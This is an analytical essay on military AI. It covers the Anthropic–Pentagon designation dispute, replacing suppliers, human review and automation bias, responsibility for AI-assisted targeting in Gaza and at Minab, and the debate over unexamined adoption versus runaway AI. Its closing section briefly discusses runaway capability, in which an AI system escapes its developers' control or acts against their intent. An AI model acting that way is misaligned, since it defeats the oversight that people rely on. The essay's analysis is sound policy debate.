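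The different wording of the two laws explains most, but not all, of the disagreement between the courts. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism had led to the designation, while the D.C. Circuit attributed it to the company's refusal to accept a contract term. The courts also drew different conclusions about the operation. Lin noted that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about it and that, before the designation, Amodei had assured the Pentagon the company had no objection.

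On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the designation under the 2018 law as binding in the meantime.

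For several weeks, contractors were also unsure what the government had banned. Hegseth's announcement covered all commercial activity with Anthropic. But Justice Department lawyers later told Lin's court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. By then, more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation.

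### Should a company's policy bind an elected government?

Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, but not the head of an AI company. If a supplier decides which lawful operations its product may support, a contract that few legislators have read can impose limits on the military that Congress never passed. Each supplier's rules would differ, and a company could tighten its own after a change of owner. In Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier of mission-critical AI reserving control over how the military lawfully uses it.

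The government's argument is even stronger when time is short. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them to get an exception to one of the exclusions. They may have meant this as a concession, but a commander under missile attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone. "Any lawful use" could even help accountability, because it makes the department answerable for every use and prevents officials from blaming a supplier's policy.

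Excluding Anthropic from contractors' work has a separate justification. If a weapons maker builds Claude into its software, the Pentagon may inherit Anthropic's terms without having agreed to them. Michael made a version of this argument on CNBC on 20 November, according to *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost on the minor website Freedom Bunker. He said that Anthropic's terms rule out weapons development and battlefield management, which is much broader than the two exclusions Lin described.

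However, "any lawful use" is only as strict as the law, which does little to restrict either excluded use. In a letter to Hegseth, Warren (2026) pointed out that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons in war, and that it regularly acquires huge commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the department wrote that directive and can change it.

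Suppose the department lawfully buys location records for 10 million phones. An analyst who can trace 20 owners a day would need well over a thousand years to trace them all, so the slowness of the work protects nearly everyone. A model might do it in a week. That would remove the practical protection without any change in the law, and a clause in the contract for the model might be the only rule against tracing all the owners.

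A supplier may also know things about its model that the buyer doesn't. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from Anthropic's understanding of Claude's capabilities and failure modes, not from doubts about how the department conducts operations. This knowledge is a good reason to listen to the company about reliability, but a weaker reason to listen to it about surveillance, because an accurate model could do more damage there than an inaccurate one.

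Seventeen former national-security officials, who served under presidents of both parties, asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its Anthropic ruling. They warned that no company can promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

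Contract limits are nevertheless a weak check. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov, and it gave up most of its restrictions during the talks. Deeks expected companies to restrain secret agencies only as long as the government needed their cooperation, and in this case the government went to Anthropic's competitors. A statute would protect people whichever supplier won the contract. It would also answer the government's main objection, because elected legislators would have written it. The government's case supports turning down Anthropic's terms, buying elsewhere and perhaps keeping Claude out of contractors' military products. It doesn't support the wider ban Hegseth first announced, which would have stopped a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude in its accounts department.

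### Taking the model out

Some civilian agencies dropped Claude almost at once, and many of their employees probably switched to a different chatbot. The General Services Administration suspended it on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week.

The Pentagon took much longer. On 5 March its chief information officer gave every component 180 days, until 1 September. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The work on Maven had moved "months ago". He didn't explain what the 90% measured, and the remaining tenth may have been trivial or the hardest part.

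Vendor lock-in makes it slow, costly or dangerous for a buyer to leave a supplier, and for the Pentagon, leaving Anthropic was at least slow. The Pentagon called Anthropic a threat to national security but required it to keep providing Claude for up to six months. It also reportedly used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran after its talks with the company collapsed. Michael conceded that relying on a single model would have been a mistake even without the dispute.

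Six or seven months is still quick compared with the years the Federal Aviation Administration needed to replace its computers. A language model takes in text and returns text, so engineers can connect a new one fairly easily. It is harder to find out whether the new model does each job as well as the old one. Michael reported that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. Users can judge speed in a minute, but they may never discover that a new model misses more warnings than the old one, such as 7 in 100 instead of 4.

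Work that people produce with a model also remains after the model is removed. The Justice Department's lawyers said the section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national-security system. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members faced a compliance crisis because they had built Claude-assisted work into products they sold to the government.

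### The new suppliers and their contracts

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their technology on its classified networks: SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements allow "lawful operational use", and the department presented them as a way to avoid vendor lock-in. They do not give it eight interchangeable models, because Amazon and Oracle are useful mainly for the computers that run models. According to Warren, Reflection had not yet released a model to the public.

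The Pentagon published almost nothing about the terms. In her letter of 6 July, Warren asked Hegseth ten questions and requested answers by 20 July. She asked for the full text of each contract and whether the department had offered any of the eight companies terms that it had refused Anthropic. She also asked how the department checks AI-generated targeting information and what tests it uses to compare suppliers' models.

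On 25 March, six Democratic members of the U.S. Senate (2026) sent nine questions to companies including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and xAI, to be answered by 3 April. They asked which models the Pentagon had, whether anyone had tested them for lethal autonomous warfare, and whether the contracts contained enforceable protections against bulk surveillance. The senators, who included Mark Warner and Christopher Coons, described suppliers' safeguards as reasonable in the interim, but wrote that the ultimate responsibility for binding rules lies with Congress.

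Some contracts may let a company's engineers work inside classified systems. The senators asked how an engineer who saw misuse there could alert executives who have no security clearance. Even a conscientious supplier would find this hard to arrange. Without such a warning, the executives cannot answer for how their product is used, even though one of their employees knows about the misuse. The senators also asked when a supplier would inform Congress of unlawful or unethical use, and whether any contract restricts it from doing so.

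OpenAI has since published a partial answer, though not as a reply to the letter. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes an 8 July statement in which OpenAI wrote that its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes automated decisions and directing autonomous weapons systems.

The first two closely resemble the exclusions that the Pentagon would not accept from Anthropic. The department may have given one company what it had denied another, or the wording may differ in a way that matters. For example, a clause that bans only illegal surveillance adds no restriction beyond "any lawful use". Nobody can tell which explanation is right without reading the contracts.

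### Decision sovereignty

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose that armed forces should treat every commercial model as a part they can replace. They define decision sovereignty as a state's control over six elements of a decision that AI supports. The undisputed facts in Lin's order and Michael's remarks show roughly who held each of them while the Pentagon used Claude Gov:

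| Element | Who held it |
|---|---|
| Policy: which outputs may inform which actions | The Pentagon, apart from the two exclusions |
| Routing: which model does which task | The Pentagon, but it relied on only one model |
| Version: when to install or replace a model | The Pentagon, choosing among models that Anthropic trained |
| Constraint: refusals and limits on use | Both |
| Audit: records of what happened | The Pentagon held the prompts, and Anthropic knew how it had trained the model |
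| Action: final approval | The Pentagon |

On this reading, the Pentagon already had most of its decision sovereignty and mainly lacked a second model. That weakens Hegseth's claim that Anthropic was trying to "seize veto power" over operations. It also suggests that much of the remedy was available before the dispute and did not require a designation.

Wei and Shu would put a layer of government-controlled software between the models and the people who act on their output. It would choose a model for each task, apply the state's own limits, send important cases to a person and record everything. If a supplier withdrew, officials would switch to another model and keep the same rules and records. Wei and Shu suggest that buyers ask whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

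A case from Ukraine shows why the test is useful, though it involves communications rather than AI. Ukrainian forces began relying on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, later said he had refused an emergency request to activate coverage as far as Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, because doing so would have made the company complicit in a major act of war. His refusal took effect at once because SpaceX operates the network. Anthropic could not have done the same to a copy of Claude Gov on a classified network, so where a system runs matters at least as much as its contract. SpaceX is now one of the Pentagon's eight suppliers for classified work.

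Wei and Shu acknowledge that their proposal has no experimental support. They also keep the internal methods of their design secret, although the proposal is meant to make military AI easier to audit. The government also has to obtain the necessary data rights when it signs the contract. GAO found that the Federal Emergency Management Agency couldn't share the results of its own damage model because it lacked certain data rights. Similarly, a ministry could own a logging system but have no right to give the logs to an outside investigator or a rival supplier.

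Whoever builds the middle layer, the platform around the model, may become the new source of lock-in. The Pentagon replaced Claude within Maven fairly quickly, but it did not replace Palantir, which built Maven. If a department can change its model in a month but can't change the platform, it has moved its dependence from the model supplier to the platform supplier.

Keeping models replaceable also requires a lot of testing. Suppose a command uses a model for 12 tasks and wants 300 test cases for each. It needs 3,600 test runs to approve one model and 10,800 to keep three ready. Under Hegseth's 30-day deadline for new models, it may have to repeat much of this work every month. The department can leave a supplier if it has a spare model that nobody has tested on the actual tasks, but commanders won't know how often the spare is wrong until they have begun to rely on it.

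## Does a human decision-maker close the gap?

A commander who doesn't know how often a model is wrong can still say that a person approves every consequential decision. In principle, that person can catch mistakes that testers missed and explain the decision afterwards.

A human decision-maker can close the gap only if she has enough time to examine each recommendation, enough competence to recognise a mistake, and information from outside the system. Without outside information, she can only check whether the system's output is consistent with itself. She also needs real power to refuse, which she lacks if refusing would damage her career or if the file would then go to a colleague who will sign it. Hegseth's threat to the funding of exercises that neglect AI may make an officer hesitate to reject an AI system's advice even when the rules allow her to.

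### A thousand recommendations a day

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations a day, 100 of them wrong, and human reviewers reject 30 of the wrong ones and approve everything else. The remaining 70 errors go ahead, each with a human signature. Review lowers the error rate from 10% of all recommendations to about 7.2% of those approved. An auditor who reads the approval log will find a human decision in every case and no sign that the reviewers miss most of the errors.

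More time would help, though how much depends on the task. The table shows the results if one minute of review catches 30% of the errors a reviewer could find, and each further minute catches 30% of those that remain. In the last column, 40 of the 100 daily errors are also assumed to come from outdated records. The reviewer sees the same outdated records, so she can't find these errors however long she looks.

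| Time per recommendation | Reviewer hours a day | Wrong ones approved if all errors can be found | Wrong ones approved if 40 can't be found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 6 | 89 | 93 |
| 1 minute | 17 | 70 | 82 |
| 5 minutes | 83 | 17 | 50 |
| 10 minutes | 167 | 3 | 42 |

Reviewing each case for ten minutes would take about 21 people working eight-hour shifts, compared with about two for a one-minute review. A commander who bought the system to save time and staff will be reluctant to pay for the other 19. If the records are out of date, adding those reviewers would only reduce daily errors from 82 to 42. A recent photograph or a call to someone who knows the area would probably help more than another five minutes at the same screen.

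### What experiments have found

Automation bias leads reviewers to accept bad advice from a machine. They can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice when the evidence favours it.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify an aircraft as their own country's or an enemy's by the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most of these, a supposed teammate, either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, then suggested an answer that was randomly right or wrong. Participants could then change their own answer, and did so 23% of the time.

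People with some knowledge and experience of AI deferred to it most. Their predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. The advice was often right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake, but the pattern suggests that a short introduction to AI could make some reviewers too trusting.

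Soldiers may behave differently from the public. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point, who took the same test, with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all the easier trials, including those in which the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as skill at the task. The comparison is only suggestive, because the cadets were volunteers who took the test three years after the public did, and they are not yet officers.

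Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure may overstate their aversion to AI advice. The 516 trials counted for the cadets make up nearly all of the easier trials with an AI aid, so the figure seems to include cadets who kept a correct answer after the algorithm gave the same one.

The study *Black Box Warfare* came closer to real targeting. Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, and two colleagues built a replica of a military targeting aid and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the AI than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference.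 In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. The study compared two sources of advice, so a participant who approved too many strikes from both would show no bias towards the machine.

Both military studies weaken the common assumption that officers will sign whatever a computer recommends. But participants in neither study had to work through hundreds of recommendations a day for months. Reviewers may also become careless when a system is usually right. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Suppose a system makes 100 errors a day and reviewers catch 30. If a better system made only 10, and its reviewers relaxed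 and caught one, nine errors would get through instead of 70. That is a large improvement, but safety would then depend almost entirely on the people who built and tested the system.

None of these experiments used a language model. Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) describes a study in which people with a language model's help were better at spotting phishing emails and ranking passwords. On harder tasks, such as matching defences to complex threats, they sometimes followed the model's wrong suggestions. Defense One (2026) reported a finding by Wharton business school researchers that users of language models spend less and less time checking the results.

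*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, a 2025 paper, notes that a language model's answer can be partially correct or subjective, which makes excessive trust harder to measure. An aircraft in the experiments was either friendly or hostile, but an intelligence summary about a building may contain nine accurate sentences and one false one, so an officer who accepts it would be mostly right.

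### Who takes the blame?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". People normally blame someone for what a machine does only if that person could have predicted and controlled it. A learning machine follows rules that its maker did not write and its operator cannot foresee. Matthias concluded that in some cases nobody can justly be held responsible for the harm.

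Other philosophers, including Daniel Tigard in 2021, deny that there is such a gap. One reason to doubt it is that an official who deploys an unpredictable system can be blamed for that choice, just as someone who lets a strange dog loose in a playground can't excuse himself by saying he didn't know it would bite. She may not know which recommendations will be wrong, but she can find out roughly how many will be. An organisation can also owe an explanation and compensation even if none of its members is to blame.

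These objections are persuasive about the people who choose a system, but less so about a reviewer who neither chose it nor knows its error rate. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish was concerned that people in that position can become a "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. The term describes cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it, although the operator had little control over what happened.

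One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable, but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but also that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly. A company that asks someone to watch a mostly reliable machine for hours can expect their attention to drift.

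Matthias feared that nobody would be responsible, while Elish feared that the wrong person would be blamed. Both can happen together. Investigators can easily identify the reviewer who signed one of the 70 wrong recommendations, and they may stop there without asking who gave her only a minute to check it. The Australian Army Research Centre also describes a concern that soldiers who can blame their tools for mistakes will take less care to prevent them.

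### AI-supported targeting in Gaza

Israel's army uses AI to help prepare targets in Gaza, but the army and its critics disagree about how carefully people review the results. According to GRIP (2025), a Belgian research institute, the army's Habsora system, also called the Gospel, reportedly produced up to 100 targets a day, whereas human analysts used to find about 50 a year. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender marked people as suspected militants and another, Where's Daddy, alerted the army when those people went home. *Black Box Warfare*, quoted by a commenter on Schneier on Security, recounts reports that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets and that many operators approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds.

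The army rejects much of this. It describes Lavender as a database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence, according to Sharma in the *Journal of Defence Studies*. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE reports the army's position that only a military commander can decide to use force. A senior Israeli intelligence official has said the technology identifies targets for precise strikes that do minimal damage to non-combatants.

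Some outside researchers also doubt the most dramatic reports. Kahn and colleagues, citing a *Washington Post* investigation, think reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They think the army's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders accepted. RUSI, a British defence research institute, urges caution about the capabilities people attribute to these systems. Another RUSI article, *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, nevertheless concludes from the evidence that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

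The number of strikes alone can't show how carefully people reviewed the targets. IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean research institute, argues that so many strikes support the view that people were not meaningfully in control at every stage. This is plausible, but an army can also review more targets by assigning more reviewers. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) quotes a cyber specialist who works with the US defence department and said that Israel "really weren't putting humans in the loop" to check targets. The article doesn't show that he saw the process himself. Outsiders would need the army's logs, which it has not published, to know how long reviewers took and how often they rejected targets.

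Some of the most important decisions were policies on how many civilian deaths to accept in a strike. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli army, said that in 2014 it accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant. According to NZ Herald, the Israeli human-rights group Breaking the Silence said the number had risen to about 15 for a low-level militant in the Gaza war. The army says its assessments of civilian harm follow the law of armed conflict. If the higher number is right, a reviewer could confirm every fact about a strike and still approve the deaths of many civilians, because her superiors had already accepted them.

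Shereshevsky raises a related concern about lawful strikes. The law of war lets an army attack enemy forces but does not require it to attack every target, and armies have often left targets alone because they lacked the capacity. In his example, analysts might find 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system finds 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. His argument is theoretical, but if he is right, reviewers could check every target carefully without slowing the overall destruction.

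### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. The Trump administration first suggested that Iran was to blame, but weapons analysts identified the fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have.

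In September, Bloomberg described an internal Pentagon inquiry, citing more than two dozen current and former officials. The Pentagon has not published the inquiry, so the details here rest on those officials' accounts. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Satellite images showed walls between the school and the compound by about 2017 and a football field the next year. An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

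American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff had used Maven, which combines intelligence for planners and commanders, to do in minutes much of the preparation that once took hours. Some expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reported that the Pentagon had cut the teams that work to reduce civilian harm, and that nobody from those teams reviewed the site.

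The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that none of this establishes that AI chose the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads the US command for the region, has said that people made the final decisions about what to strike. The wrong entry in the database was a human failure that began years before the war. AI seems to have contributed by helping staff prepare targets faster and by encouraging some of them to think that software was checking the intelligence.

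Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data or for spotting faulty intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the strike, according to The Free Press Journal. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is responsible for the data, but added that users can come to expect things of a system that its contract doesn't promise. If that happened here, planners thought Maven checked the data, Palantir thought the government did, and the analyst's note stayed where neither would find it. An inquiry that blamed only the officer who approved the strike would be an example of what Elish warned about.

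A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a second strike, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. That standard is well below the one required for a criminal conviction, and the mission's report isn't binding. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

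### Directive 3000.09 and the law of command

The Pentagon's main rule on human control of weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it last rewrote in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. The department must test these weapons under realistic conditions, and anyone who authorises or operates them must follow the law of war. Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, unless an exemption or a waiver for urgent need applies.

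The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Maven doesn't fit this definition because it only recommends, and neither does a Tomahawk flying to a target an officer has selected. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so software like Maven can shape thousands of strikes without going through the senior review. The law of war and the Pentagon's ordinary targeting rules still apply to each strike, but they don't require anyone to measure how often the software is wrong.

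Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) would close this loophole. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, they propose extra oversight for any military system that depends on machine learning and contributes to decisions about lethal force, including systems that only advise a person. Their definition would cover both Maven and Lavender. It might also cover a lot of minor software, so officials would need a way to decide which uses deserve a full review.

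Command responsibility, a separate doctrine in international criminal law, makes commanders liable for crimes by their subordinates if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, and software can't commit one. An officer who honestly relies on a wrong recommendation usually hasn't committed a war crime either, so his commander isn't liable under this doctrine.

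Commanders are also responsible for their own orders. The law of war requires them to do everything feasible to verify a target, and a general who knows a system is often wrong but allows only seconds for review may have broken that duty. This is difficult to prove in a criminal court. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people because its crew and the forces on the ground had mistaken the hospital for another building. The military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, reasoning that nobody had hit the hospital intentionally. A state can owe compensation under international law even when no individual is guilty.

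### Are foundation models fit for targeting?

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that foundation models should meet the same safety standards as other military and safety-critical systems. Under those standards, engineers first ask how much risk society will accept, then test whether a system stays below that limit. Chauncey Starr, who helped found the study of risk, suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. He thought technologists should estimate the risk and elected institutions should decide whether it was acceptable. No legislature has set such a limit for AI in targeting, so in practice companies and officials who want to use the technology decide what counts as safe enough.

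Critics also doubt that a general-purpose model can be reliable in a war that differs from its training data. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model trained on images of forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Developers can test a model in more places, but they can't collect images of a future battlefield. The critics' case is strongest for models that identify people or buildings and weaker for models that translate documents or sort messages, because staff can compare the output with the original.

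Defenders reply that people make terrible mistakes without any AI, as they did at Kunduz. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. But trusting the machine can also be deadly. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries killed three allied airmen after misidentifying their aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn attribute these accidents partly to an established practice of relying on the automated settings.

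An article in War on the Rocks adds that people can't explain their own decisions as well as they think. This is a fair objection to demanding a perfect explanation from a model, though an investigator can at least cross-examine an analyst.

Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a safety limit, because AI fails in unpredictable ways that differ from human failures. They are right that an average can hide important differences. A tired analyst may misread one photograph, while a model that mistakes a certain kind of school for a barracks may repeat the mistake across a whole country. But a commander has to choose between the available methods, and if careful tests showed that a tool halved civilian deaths, refusing it because it failed in unfamiliar ways would be hard to justify. She would need to know her staff's error rate without the tool, with it, and under the time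 pressure of a real campaign, but armed forces rarely publish any of these figures.

Software might even have prevented the strike on Minab. Afterward, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. According to Zee News, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the functions had already identified some anomalies. The report gave no figures for how many of these were real errors or how many errors the software had missed.

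## Is unexamined adoption a more pressing danger than runaway capability?

As far as outsiders know, nobody had lost control of Maven when the missiles hit the school at Minab. Many critics of AI policy think that failures of this kind deserve more attention than the prospect of machines escaping human control. Unexamined adoption means putting AI into use without adequate testing, risk assessment, monitoring or a named person who answers for it. Runaway capability means AI that becomes so able and independent that its developers and users can no longer control it. The argument for dealing with adoption first has four premises:

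1. Poorly examined systems are already harming people.
2. They can go on doing so even if AI never improves again.
3. Attention to runaway AI takes effort away from examining them.
4. Once people depend on a system, they find it hard to give up.

All four claims could be true and the conclusion still false. Most describe how serious unexamined adoption is, and only the claim about attention concerns runaway AI. A broken arm hurts now and will heal badly if it isn't set soon, but a doctor may still be right to check first for bleeding in the brain. To justify putting adoption first, an advocate also has to argue that runaway capability is unlikely, distant or very hard to prevent.

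### Who makes the argument

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it is. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people kept control of them. If AI is normal in this sense, they write, harms such as mass surveillance, job losses and inequality matter far more than catastrophes, because these harms arise when people and organisations use AI to advance their own interests. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system causes a disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent, by far the most speculative of the risks they consider.

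The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, worries more about the companies that sell AI and the governments that buy it. In a 2024 paper with Meredith Whittaker, its researchers Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argued that debate over whether AI might help someone build a chemical or nuclear weapon had led people to neglect its present use in military surveillance and targeting. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit group in Berlin and Zurich, is more concerned with individual decisions. Its *Automating Society* reports describe software that European public bodies use to assess benefit claims, profile job-seekers and look for fraud. Some of this software is too simple for most people to call AI. The group wants governments to keep public registers of such systems.

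These critics disagree about how carelessly organisations behave. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis and predict slow adoption wherever mistakes have serious consequences, because regulators and markets penalise carelessness. AI Now thinks armed forces are already adopting AI carelessly. They also favour different remedies. Narayanan and Kapoor would make powerful models widely available, partly so that defenders can use them, while Khlaaf and her co-authors suggested armed forces might have to keep commercial models out of their systems.

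### Harm without any advance in AI

Many of the worst recorded cases of people being hurt by automated systems that nobody examined properly involve little or no AI. Robodebt did simple arithmetic, and Horizon was an accounting program. AI played a larger part in the Dutch childcare-benefit scandal. For several years the Dutch tax authority used a learning model to choose which claims to check, and the model gave applicants without Dutch nationality a higher risk score. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded large sums back, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. But the model only helped to select claims for inspection, and much of the damage came from strict rules that could make parents repay everything because of a small error.

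Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that the health records company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of the signs it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. This sign worked well in old records but didn't help doctors on a ward, because it appeared only after they had made the diagnosis.

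There is less evidence of harm from unexamined adoption in critical infrastructure and national security. Auditors have mostly documented missing checks, such as the 73 agriculture-department tools that began operating without authorisation, and have rarely traced an injury to a missing check. This may partly reflect where people look for harm. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures, takes its cases from news reports. The news will probably never cover a forecasting tool that makes a power company waste 2% of its fuel.

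The claim that AI can do harm without improving has strong support. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour or outcomes, such as criminal risk or child maltreatment. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, and all would keep running if every company stopped training new models.

This evidence also complicates the case for making AI the priority. If officials can wrongly put hundreds of thousands of people in debt using simple arithmetic, the problem lies largely in how they treat those people, and a law about AI may miss it. Better models can also make careless adoption more harmful, because an unexamined agent with a password can act on a wrong number, instead of just reporting it, before anyone sees the error.

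Narayanan and Kapoor concluded, more reassuringly, from their list that organisations are slow to trust complex models with serious decisions. In April 2025 they wrote that they had seen no rush to adopt AI haphazardly. Nine months later Hegseth ordered what looks rather like such a rush, although they had excluded the military. But they were probably right to distrust counts of users. A study they cite found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. If the 1.5 million people who have tried GenAI.mil are similar, the Pentagon depends on it much less than that number suggests.

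### Does fear of runaway AI distract anyone?

The complaint that talk of future disasters distracts from present harms became common in 2023. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites examples including a *Nature* editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". An existential risk is one that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future.

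In April 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, published three online experiments, with about 10,800 participants, testing the complaint that warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from present harms. Participants read news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic threat, as a source of harm today or as a benefit, and then rated how much various risks worried them. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned participants much more than existential risks did.

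People can worry about both dangers at once, at least when answering a survey. The experiments measured reactions to a few headlines, and months of alarming news might affect people differently. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals, but does not show what happens to official agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The same review reports an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

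Budgets and working hours can run out in a way that public concern does not. Suppose a government testing institute has 40 evaluators, and ministers alarmed by a rogue agent tell it to put 25 of them on loss-of-control tests. That leaves 15 for everything else, even if voters care just as much about wrong benefit decisions as before. A parliament with time for one AI bill a year faces a similar choice. But the alarm might also persuade ministers to double the institute's staff, which would leave 55 for other work. To find out which happens more often, a researcher would have to track budgets, staffing and bills for several years before and after a scare.

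Nobody seems to have done this, but American officials have given reasons for some of their cuts and omissions, and fear of runaway AI is not among them. Hegseth cut the Pentagon's test office to speed up weapons, and the agriculture department's inspector general blamed the department's missing controls on a decision to put adoption first. In these cases, the desire to have AI sooner seems to have weakened examination more than fear of losing control of it did. President Biden's order of October 2023 dealt with both dangers by requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests and telling agencies to assess AI risks in infrastructure.

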